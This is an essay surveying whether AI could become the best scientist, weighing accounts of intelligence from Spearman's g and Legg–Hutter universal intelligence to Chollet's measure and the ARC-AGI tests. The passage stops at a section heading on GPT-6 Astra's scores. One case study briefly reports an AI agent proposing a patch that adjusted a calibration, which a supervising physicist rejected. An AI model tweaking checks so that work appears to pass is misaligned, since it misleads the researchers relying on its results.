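# Whether AI Could Become the Best Scientist and the Best Knower, and How the Answer Depends on What Intelligence Is

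## What the question asks and the terms it turns on

Artificial intelligence already does a good deal of scientific work. Programs predict the shapes of proteins, design experiments, write research software and prove theorems, and a few systems go from a hypothesis to a finished paper with little human direction. Efforts to automate scientific work date back at least to 1965, when Stanford began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structures of molecules from laboratory measurements using rules of thumb taken from chemists (Manyika, 2026, *Introductory Notes*). People who follow the field closely still disagree by decades about when AI will outperform the best human scientists, or whether it will. Some of that disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly the systems improve. But two people who agree on the facts about a system can still give very different dates because they mean different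 things by intelligence.

In a 2026 exchange in the journal *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) already have artificial general intelligence, or AGI. As Erika Johnson summarizes their case for the university, they sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation; olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The best models reach the first two, and they see no reason to demand the third of a machine when hardly any human reaches it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this confuses test performance with intelligence. They do not contest the scores, and they grant that language models have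 correctly proved some open problems in mathematics, which they attribute to fast search and recombination of known techniques. They ask for reliable performance under conditions for which nobody prepared the system.

They had in mind isolated problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and larger results have followed. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, mention a proof, credited to OpenAI, that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. "Recombination" is a less plausible description of a result that size. But the result does not refute the objection, which concerns how the system reached the proof, not how hard the problem was.

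The predicted dates differ accordingly. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, dismisses the whole idea of general intelligence, so he has no date to give for its arrival. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI in January, as Fortune (2026) reported, and later in the year thought AGI possible within five years, as The Decoder reported. Both can be true if progress is fast enough. The Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims at AI systems capable of automating Nobel-quality discoveries, has a target date of 2050, though King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, thinks progress is ahead of schedule. AGI and Nobel-quality discovery are different goals, and much of the discussion about timing shifts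 from one to the other.

### Three questions

"Will AI become the best scientist?" combines three separate questions. The first is whether AI could produce better science than the best humans. The second is whether an AI system could be a scientist, which involves choosing problems, defending claims and taking responsibility for them. The third is whether it could know what it produces, which depends on one's theory of knowledge. If it could, it would be a knower, meaning that it would have knowledge itself rather than only supply it to others, as a book or instrument does.

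A case from physics shows how producing the best results can differ from being a scientist and from understanding those results. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes AI algorithms that designed new gravitational-wave detectors, instruments that hundreds of researchers had spent twenty to thirty years refining by hand. The algorithms found more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than the best human ones. Krenn and his collaborators could verify the designs by calculation, but after half a year of analysis they still could not explain why they worked. Few people would call the search program a scientist for finding these designs, and quite possibly nobody, human or machine, understood them.

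Recognition can also exceed achievement. *Project Rachel*, an AI identity documented in *AICID* (2026), published over a dozen papers, was cited, and was invited to review other people's work. It could do all of this without being good by the standard of the best scientists.

Publishers' guidelines say that an AI system cannot be a scientific author because it cannot take responsibility for what it writes. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) endorses this rule, though it calls human models of authorship inadequate for work by many AI agents. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues that responsibility requires "authorial warrant", which means grasping the reasons behind a claim well enough to understand, justify and defend it, and that AI models lack this grasp. That may be right, but it settles whether AI can be a scientist by assuming an answer to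 whether AI can know anything. The narrower point about responsibility doesn't need that assumption, since there would be nobody to hold to account within an AI system even if it produced more research than every laboratory on Earth.

Even the question about results depends on what "better science" means. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle experiment, every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. It would transform technology, but they say scientists would still want to understand how it arrived at its predictions. The oracle is clearly the best scientist if better science means better predictions, but it may not count as a scientist at all if better science means better understanding.

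### What "best" means

The comparison might be with the best individual or with the best research community. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define AGI as roughly the level of one human and artificial superintelligence as exceeding what large organizations of humans can do. The gap between the two may be smaller for machines than it sounds, because a program can run in many copies. They estimate that each year hardware gets 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times more efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power. If that continued for ten years, computing power would grow by a factor of 10 billion, enough to turn each copy running today into more than one copy for every person alive. The trend may not hold that long, and a billion copies of one model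 might not amount to a research community if they all make the same mistakes.

The question could also be about one field or all of them. A popular scheme by Morris and colleagues grades systems by the share of people they outperform at a task. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives a version in which "competent" means better than half of people, "expert" better than 90 percent, "virtuoso" better than 99 percent and "superhuman" better than everyone. AlphaGo is superhuman at the board game Go and not even competent at anything else. In science, only the superhuman grade requires a system to outperform the best scientists. The lower thresholds are less demanding than they look, because most people cannot do any organic chemistry, and a system could outperform 99 percent of them and still be of no interest to a good chemist.

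Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI will probably combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unlike any human's. If so, AI may pass the best scientists field by field over many years rather than all at once.

Human help also makes it harder to judge what an AI has done. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) reports on a physicist who supervised an AI agent as it wrote scientific software. The physicist stepped in decisively three times, to redesign the architecture, to reject a patch that adjusted the calibration, and to identify the correct formula for an anisotropic case. The agent accounted for most of the working time, but the physicist's interventions mattered more, since no agent in the study could have replaced them. This is a single case, but it shows why the claim that an AI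 did the work and the claim that it did so alone need separate evidence.

King's scale of autonomy runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, a person asks for each calculation. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments within a question that humans have fixed. At level 5, it picks important problems and invents concepts and methods without human intervention. King rightly separates autonomy from quality, because a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system makes trivial ones. If "best" only means best at one task in one field, with plenty of human help, AI met that standard years ago.

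### Instruments, assistants and AI scientists

An instrument extends what people can perceive or calculate, but people still supply the question and interpret the answer. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) gives the telescope and the microscope as examples. An assistant helps with parts of research, such as searching the literature or analysing data, while a person directs it closely. An AI scientist carries out several stages of research itself, from hypothesis to written result, with limited human direction.

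King, who has built such machines, sets a stricter standard for calling a system a scientist. It must complete a full cycle, going from a hypothesis to an experiment and using the observations to revise its beliefs. If there is any break in the cycle, he considers the system a tool. His model is Adam, a robot he built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam represented rival hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics and used the data to revise the probability of each hypothesis. By the same standard, he classes The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that automates machine-learning research up to and including the written paper, as an automated workflow. He concludes that no existing system matches a first-rate human scientist in breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy.

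AlphaFold is the best test of these distinctions. This Google DeepMind system uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict the shape into which it folds. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen postulated in 1972 that the sequence fully determines the shape, but a typical protein has far too many possible configurations to search one by one. AlphaFold learned the relation from data and reached the accuracy of experiment. According to Manyika, over 200 million structures have been released and more than 3.3 million scientists have used them. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the Morris table with AlphaFold in the top grade for narrow tasks.

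Usage varies. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) includes AlphaFold among systems that reason autonomously. That seems a stretch, because people chose the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, and the training data, and AlphaFold doesn't propose explanations or revise them when experiments contradict them. In *Should We Expect AI to ‘Do’ Science?*, the philosopher Buccella (2026) understates what AlphaFold contributes when she writes that it provides no new knowledge on its own and only makes the analysis of existing information more efficient. A correct protein structure that nobody has measured is new knowledge for biologists, whatever produced it. Her claim is more plausible about AlphaFold itself, which is an exceptionally good instrument, than about its results.

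### How a language model comes to do research

Most recent AI scientists run on language models, which are a different kind of model from AlphaFold. To train one, software first cuts an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it weighs how strongly each earlier token bears on the others and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers so that the token that did come next would have received a slightly higher probability, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters any chemistry by hand, but having some chemistry in the network makes the next line of a chemistry paper easier to predict. Jimenez and colleagues deny that such models understand concepts as humans do, but observe that the networks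 reconstruct concepts people recognize because this is an efficient way to encode the text.

At this point the model can continue a text in the manner of its sources, good or bad. Later training by reward changes what it tends to produce. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Some scores reflect which answer people prefer. Others come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests or the final answer is correct, and these matter more for science. With such checks, the model no longer needs a written solution to imitate, and it can learn to work at a problem for a long time, trying an approach, finding the error and starting over. The method suits subjects where answers can be checked easily and with certainty, which probably partly explains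 why AI has progressed faster in mathematics and programming than in biology.

A model's numbers are set in training and normally don't change while it answers. A system can still spend more computing on a hard question, produce many candidate answers and keep those that pass checks. It can also look things up, run code and operate laboratory equipment. A model that plans and carries out a series of such actions to reach a goal is an agent. Jimenez and colleagues describe teams of four agents, in which one proposes a model of the data, another looks for inconsistencies, another tests the predictions and a controller coordinates them. They report that Denario, a multi-agent prototype that some of them built, found on its own the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of a known defect. Such a success might come from what the network absorbed in training, from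 what the system looked up, or simply from trying many candidates, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the final answer.

### Knowledge and general intelligence

Knowledge here means a stock of facts, methods and skills already in hand, and general intelligence means the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. A taxi driver with thirty years in one city will ordinarily reach the station before a newcomer who is good at working things out, because the driver knows the way. If both were in a foreign town without a map, the driver's knowledge would help little, and whoever could infer more from the street signs, the tram lines and the direction of the crowd would get there first. Psychologists make a related distinction between crystallized and fluid ability.

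A language model has been trained on material about nearly every kind of problem on record. It can usually solve these problems, but it is very hard to find one that would show whether it could succeed without having seen such material. Research at the frontier is supposed to provide problems of that kind.

The two are harder to separate than the example suggests, since even the visitor knows what a station looks like. King concludes from DENDRAL that intelligence depends on extensive, structured knowledge of a field as well as on general methods of inference. Manyika reports that the computer scientist Richard Sutton draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI, which is that building human knowledge into a system helps for a while and then blocks progress.

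This section distinguishes five accounts of intelligence. The first includes the definition that Quattrociocchi and colleagues take from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. The second concerns adapting, which a map of AGI definitions reproduced by The Decoder separates from performing. The third reflects the lesson of DENDRAL. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, illustrates the fourth when he describes AlphaGo's move 37 as a straight-A student's answer to a question already set by the rules of Go. The physicist Max Tegmark, in Manyika's summary, makes a similar point about astronomy: if a model forecasts the planets' paths almost perfectly but can't work out Kepler's laws, he regards that as engineering and not physics. The fifth fits Buccella's picture of science as skilled practice and debate among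 people who share a craft. One person can hold several of these accounts at once, but they set different conditions.

| What intelligence is | What must happen before AI outperforms the best scientists |
|---|---|
| General problem-solving power, or many separate abilities | AI solves harder problems than they do across the sciences; if the abilities are separate, the weakest ones that research needs must catch up too |
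| Learning efficiently from little | AI masters unfamiliar phenomena from as few observations as they need |
| Accumulated and shared knowledge | AI systems add to, check and pass on a common stock of knowledge better than research communities do |
| The making of new explanations | AI finds problems nobody has posed and creates theories that explain them |
| Bodily, tacit and social skill | AI acquires the craft of the laboratory and a working part in the arguments through which scientists settle claims |

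## Intelligence as general problem-solving power, or as many separate abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single ability, g for "general intelligence", contributed to all of them. Later testing has confirmed the pattern, with an average correlation between two such tests of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives two further reasons to take g seriously. Estimates of it from independently constructed sets of tests correlate at over 0.95, and it predicts how well people do in education and at work.

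If g is a real capacity that drives performance in every field, a machine with more of it than any person should eventually do better physics, chemistry and biology. But correlations between test scores don't by themselves establish that g is such a capacity. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, which would be a cause in the mind. One can accept the summary while denying the cause, as Godfrey Thomson did. He suggested that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores on two tests correlate when the tests share some of these processes. Similarly, a school with more money will tend to have both a better chemistry laboratory and a better orchestra, but this correlation doesn't imply a single ability for chemistry and music.

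Other psychologists divided intelligence into separate abilities. Louis Thurstone identified seven primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualization and reasoning, and Howard Gardner argued that linguistic, musical and logical-mathematical ability, among others, are separate intelligences. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes a popular compromise, a hierarchy with g at the top and more specialized abilities below it. Under this view, a person could have both a high g and an exceptional ear for music.

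### A formula for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any machine, so they could not rely on tests written for people. They turned their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

The agent, π, is anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or of guessing how many of two coins will land heads. V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string has no description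 much shorter than itself. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of complexity. Σ is the sum of the weighted rewards over every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle reproduce. This total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple hypotheses. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but a test that marked 58 as correct would be a poor one. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

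The measure gives sensible results for some familiar cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because it scores highly in one complex environment and fails everywhere else. *Universal Intelligence* ranks it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, then picks the best action 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. This program would lose every game of chess, but it could learn a little in almost any environment.

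In a toy case with only three environments, whose complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Intermediate | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Complex | 0.125 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.6875 | 0.575 |

Agent A is more intelligent by this measure, although B performs perfectly in the complex environment and A performs very poorly in it. A complex environment can still be easy, since it might give full rewards whatever the agent does. But suppose this one is also the hardest and represents an unsolved problem in science. Anyone who wanted the problem solved would choose B, so the most intelligent agent and the best scientist can be different agents. The gap could be much wider in real cases, because the shortest description of a research problem in chemistry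 would be far longer than three bits, and solving the problem would therefore add almost nothing to Υ.

Legg and Hutter could fairly reply that they set out to define generality, and that an agent with a very high Υ would also learn chemistry. This is convincing for agents near the top of the scale, but much less so for those lower down, which include all real systems.

The ranking also depends on the weights. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) doubts that these weights are right and prefers, for groups of agents, the average complexity of the environments in which the group does significantly better than chance. Suppose random play earns 0.1 in each environment of the toy case. A beats chance in the two simpler environments, whose average complexity is 1.5 bits, while B beats chance in all three, whose average is 2 bits. B now ranks higher than A.

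Another problem is that K depends on the computer language (strictly, the "reference machine") used to write the shortest program. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, and they expect that number to be small for any reasonable choice. But even ten extra bits reduce a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, with a suitable reference machine, performance in any one environment can determine an agent's score almost completely. For example, Deep Blue might score very highly in a language where a single symbol means "chess". One remedy is to require the simplest possible reference machine, which would at least stop people from choosing one to suit their favourite agent.

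No program can calculate K exactly, so Υ is a definition and not a usable test. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score especially high, since much of the human brain specializes in processing sensory information.

### The case that general intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, require much less than a high Υ. They look for breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. As Johnson explains, they do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability. If people have general intelligence despite their mistakes and gaps, a machine can too. People judge one another's intelligence by conversation and by the problems they solve, without inspecting brains.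 Chen and colleagues want the same standard for machines, which already do better than many humans on it.

They also try to show that several supposed requirements for intelligence are unnecessary. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, so movement is not essential. An oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent, so a system need not set its own goals. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year, so slow learning doesn't count against current ability.

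Philosophers raised objections in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for the profession. Daniel Story rightly noted that the definition shifts. Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then reject motor tasks as an "anthropocentric bias", although their own definition refers to humans. They could fix this by saying openly which tasks count. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in novel situations and to adapt as it pursues them. The oracle is a weak answer to Conner because it works only if answering questions is enough, which is the point in dispute. It is weaker still for science, where deciding what to ask is a large part of the work.

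Tim Maudlin objects that an enormous look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could in principle pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Intelligence must therefore depend on how a system produces its answers as well as on what the answers are. Maudlin thinks it reasonable to infer intelligence from a person's answers but not from a computer's, because we know that other people work in roughly the way we do. The look-up table example shows that behaviour cannot define intelligence, but it has less force against claims about results in science, because whoever fills in the table must already have the answers, and nobody has the answer to an open problem.

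Vannacci (2026) makes a related argument in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*. The human mind is still partly unexplained, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by statistical prediction of tokens. He argues that this mechanism already explains what the models do, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. He would accept artificial general intelligence only on evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. It is hard to see how any computer could meet this condition, since a complete account of a program's mechanism would explain everything it does. By the same reasoning, humans would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscience had fully explained the mind. Knowing how engineers trained a model also falls well short of knowing how it solved a particular problem, as Bergen, one of the four authors,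 says himself.

Kenny Easwaran pointed out that the rest of Chen and colleagues' argument depends on the assumption that humans have general intelligence. They set aside the view that nobody does.

If their conclusion is correct, it still says little about when AI will outperform the best scientists, because they do not require revolutionary discoveries.

### No single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they deny that anyone can combine performance across all those goals and environments into one number without making arbitrary choices. One formula might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, but an equally plausible formula will give a very different result. They call this a nonlinear model, in contrast to the linear model in which AI progresses from narrow intelligence through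 human level to superintelligence. The problem of choosing a reference machine supports their view, because even the most principled set of weights available depends partly on that choice.

They somewhat overstate what follows. If one system does at least as well as another at everything, and better at some things, it ranks higher under any sensible weighting. AI could therefore become the better scientist overall even without a single scale. The nonlinear model rules out a definite overall ranking only while each side still has its own strengths.

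Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that situation to last. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI's architecture, training and goals have so little in common with ours, and they expect its failures to seem strange to us too. For example, researchers can make an otherwise reliable image classifier give an absurd label by altering an image so slightly that no person would notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that such classifiers understand nothing. Strange errors don't by themselves show that an AI lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that humans lack it.

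So neither a bizarre error on one task nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has broad ability. IQ scores may go along with other abilities in people, but that need not hold for AI systems. Likewise, an AI system's success in mathematics is only weak evidence of how it would do in ecology. Strange errors are still a practical problem in research. Scientists learn where a colleague is likely to slip and check those places, but if nobody can anticipate a system's errors, they have to check everything.

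Noah Smith accepts that AI is uneven but argues, in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, that it is already superintelligent. He notes that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and that his rabbit has sharper hearing, yet nobody doubts that humans are more intelligent. Computers had superhuman memory and speed before language models, which added language, pattern recognition and the handling of concepts at roughly human level. The combination can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be expert in every subject at once, which no human can do. Smith thinks it possible that AI will never greatly exceed people in judgement or taste, and that this will hardly matter.

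Nick Bostrom, who made "superintelligence" a standard term, used it to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Smith uses the word differently and doesn't claim that AI has reached that point. He is best read as claiming that superhuman speed and memory, combined with human-level judgement, would produce better science than humans can. That is plausible where the bottleneck is reading, calculation or checking many possibilities, but reading faster helps less with choosing a promising problem.

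### Do language models have a g?

The more closely abilities correlate, the less information a single scale of intelligence loses. Several researchers have measured this correlation in language models by applying Spearman's method, using models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of mental tests.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository, using scores downloaded in March 2024. After removing near-duplicates, they compared the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the differences in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. They had originally hypothesized four distinct abilities under the general one, but this structure gave no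 interpretable solution. The statistical model that fit had a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading.

Other samples give broadly similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models in which the correlation was weaker, averaging 0.56.

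Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 to see how the pattern changes over time. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, one component explained 90 percent of the variation. That figure is high partly because newer models are better at everything, and any set of tests will look closely related if the sample mixes weak old models with strong new ones. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed only how far each model fell above or below the line. The figure dropped to 77 percent, which is still a strong general factor.

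He also found that the factor weakened over time. It explained 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 percent among those released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to specialization, as companies stopped simply building larger versions of the same design. Each group had only seven models, so the decline could easily reflect which models happened to be included. A second factor seems to appear among models released after September 2024, but he had complete data for only four of them and says he cannot confirm it.

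Krakauer's evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another is weaker than he suggests. After subtracting the general component, he finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative. But the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to that component, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. If the leftovers are similar in size, their average correlation has to be about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. He also finds that competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with coding. These pairings are more informative, because the subtraction doesn't force any particular pair to correlate positively.

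A general factor in models would probably not mean what g means in people. People in a psychological study are roughly a sample from a natural population, whereas models are successive products of a few companies, which train them on overlapping text and tune them with known benchmarks in mind. A factor across models could reflect the money and computing power behind each one, as with the well-funded school. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more adjustable numbers tended to have higher general scores (a correlation of 0.54), with diminishing returns at larger sizes.

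The tests contribute to the result too. Models don't get tired, so a test can contain hundreds of questions and produce very consistent scores, which raises correlations. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their shorter tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. They had no tests of spatial ability, and they leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, as a school exam does. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own single factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising scores don't show that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks leave many of them untested.

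Even a perfect general factor would not show how able any model is. Ten weak chess players who are equally weak at draughts would still produce a strong correlation between the two games if the slightly better chess players were also slightly better at draughts. In people, much of the credibility of g, the general factor, comes from the fact that it predicts performance outside the test room. Neither Krakauer nor Ilić and Gignac tested whether the general factor in models predicts success in research, which would be the most useful thing to know.

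### One date or many

If intelligence is one general capacity, AI should overtake the best scientists across the sciences within a fairly short period. Some fields would lag because experiments take time or data are scarce, but the same improvement would advance them all. Progress in one field would then be good evidence about the others, and it would make sense to ask for a single date when AI would become the best scientist.

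If abilities are separate, AI should surpass scientists field by field, and even task by task within a field. It might be far ahead at proving theorems while still worse than a good graduate student at noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. It could eventually surpass scientists in every field, but the last might come decades after the first.

The benchmark studies fit the general view better than its critics might expect, at least for answering written questions. They cannot settle the question for science, because the benchmarks include so little of what scientists do. A better test would track the same AI systems on real research problems in mathematics, chemistry, biology and the social sciences, and check whether the systems that improve most in one field also improve most in the others, after allowing for their release dates.

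## Intelligence as learning efficiently from little

In the 1940s Raymond Cattell, a psychologist who had worked with Spearman, proposed that Spearman's g was two abilities. People use fluid ability on problems that nothing they have learned prepares them for, such as finding the rule behind a row of unfamiliar shapes. Crystallized ability is the ability to use what they have already learned, such as vocabulary or long division. Cattell thought people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge, which would explain why scores on tests of the two abilities correlate. The scores diverge later in life because fluid ability starts to decline in early adulthood, while vocabulary holds up for decades.

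In people, then, a large store of knowledge is fair evidence of the ability that built it. It is much weaker evidence in a language model, which was trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of years. Krakauer compares a language model to a library. A library contains answers to more questions than any of its readers could answer, but nobody thinks it is intelligent.

Comparing a language model to a library works well for explaining where the model's knowledge came from, but less well for explaining what it does with that knowledge. A library's reader has to find the right book and apply it to a case the book doesn't mention, while a language model does some of this work itself. People who see intelligence as efficient learning want to measure how much of this work a model can do on problems its training data doesn't cover.

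### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave the view a precise form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalize from that experience. Leaving out some refinements, his formula for a single task is:

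intelligence = skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Skill is how well the system performs after learning. Built-in knowledge is the part of the solution that the system contained before it saw the task. Experience is the relevant new information it received while learning, so an example that repeats what it already knew adds no experience. Generalization difficulty is the share of the final solution that the best solution to the practice cases would not supply. It is close to zero when the test repeats the practice cases, so memorizing them adds almost nothing to the system's measured intelligence. Chollet defines all of these quantities except skill by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter define complexity, and nobody can calculate them exactly.

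Suppose two systems learn to spot a rare defect in microscope images, and both reach 90 percent accuracy, system A after seeing 10 images and system B after 10,000. If we roughly count each image as one unit of new information, give both systems built-in knowledge worth 10 images, and set the difficulty at 0.5, A scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.0225 and B scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (10 + 10,000) ≈ 0.000045. By this measure, A is about 500 times as intelligent as B on this task, although they would score the same on an ordinary test of skill.

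Now suppose A's makers had loaded it in advance with knowledge worth 10,000 images. Its denominator would become 10,010, and its score would fall to B's. An observer would still see A master the task from ten images, and would probably call it a brilliant learner. Stored knowledge can therefore look like intelligence, which makes the definition hard to apply to a system whose training data nobody outside the company has seen.

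Chollet applied this view of intelligence to AI in a June 2024 conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll. He said that a chess program whose author anticipated every case has no intelligence, because the intelligence was the programmer's. Language models do learn, but they need so many examples that he rated their intelligence very low. He also thought they "cannot invent anything" because they only interpolate between data points. He was talking about models that mainly predict text. A few months later, companies released the first models trained by reward to reason at length before answering.

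### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the definition with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed outline. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the idea that objects persist and the difference between inside and outside. Each task has its own rule, so remembering other tasks should not help, and a few examples are too few for statistical learning. In terms of the formula, the test is designed to hold built-in knowledge equal and keep experience small.

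For years, results on Chollet's ARC test looked like strong evidence for his view. Language models improved at nearly everything else, but most AI approaches scored below 20 percent on ARC until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That year a competition entry reached 53.5 percent, using a model that adjusted its parameters on each task's examples before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, then made rapid progress. Chollet responded, in comments Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, that passing shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little indication of how much of it a system has.

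ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the original but requires several steps of reasoning. A typical task takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the original. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90 percent on both versions, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small video games of the same name. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must try actions to see what they do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The designers left out numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go". To make sure the games differed from one another, they also checked whether one program could solve two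 games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished it. Alberto writes that humans reliably score above 90 percent, but the average person doesn't seem to come close. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games, which are the easier ones.

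The scores measure efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation divides a typical successful human player's number of moves by the AI's and squares the result, so an AI that needs 100 moves where the human needed 10 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. An AI can score 25 percent overall either by solving a quarter of the games as efficiently as the human player or by solving all of them in twice as many moves.

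At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. That summer, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 30.2 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the set-up.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

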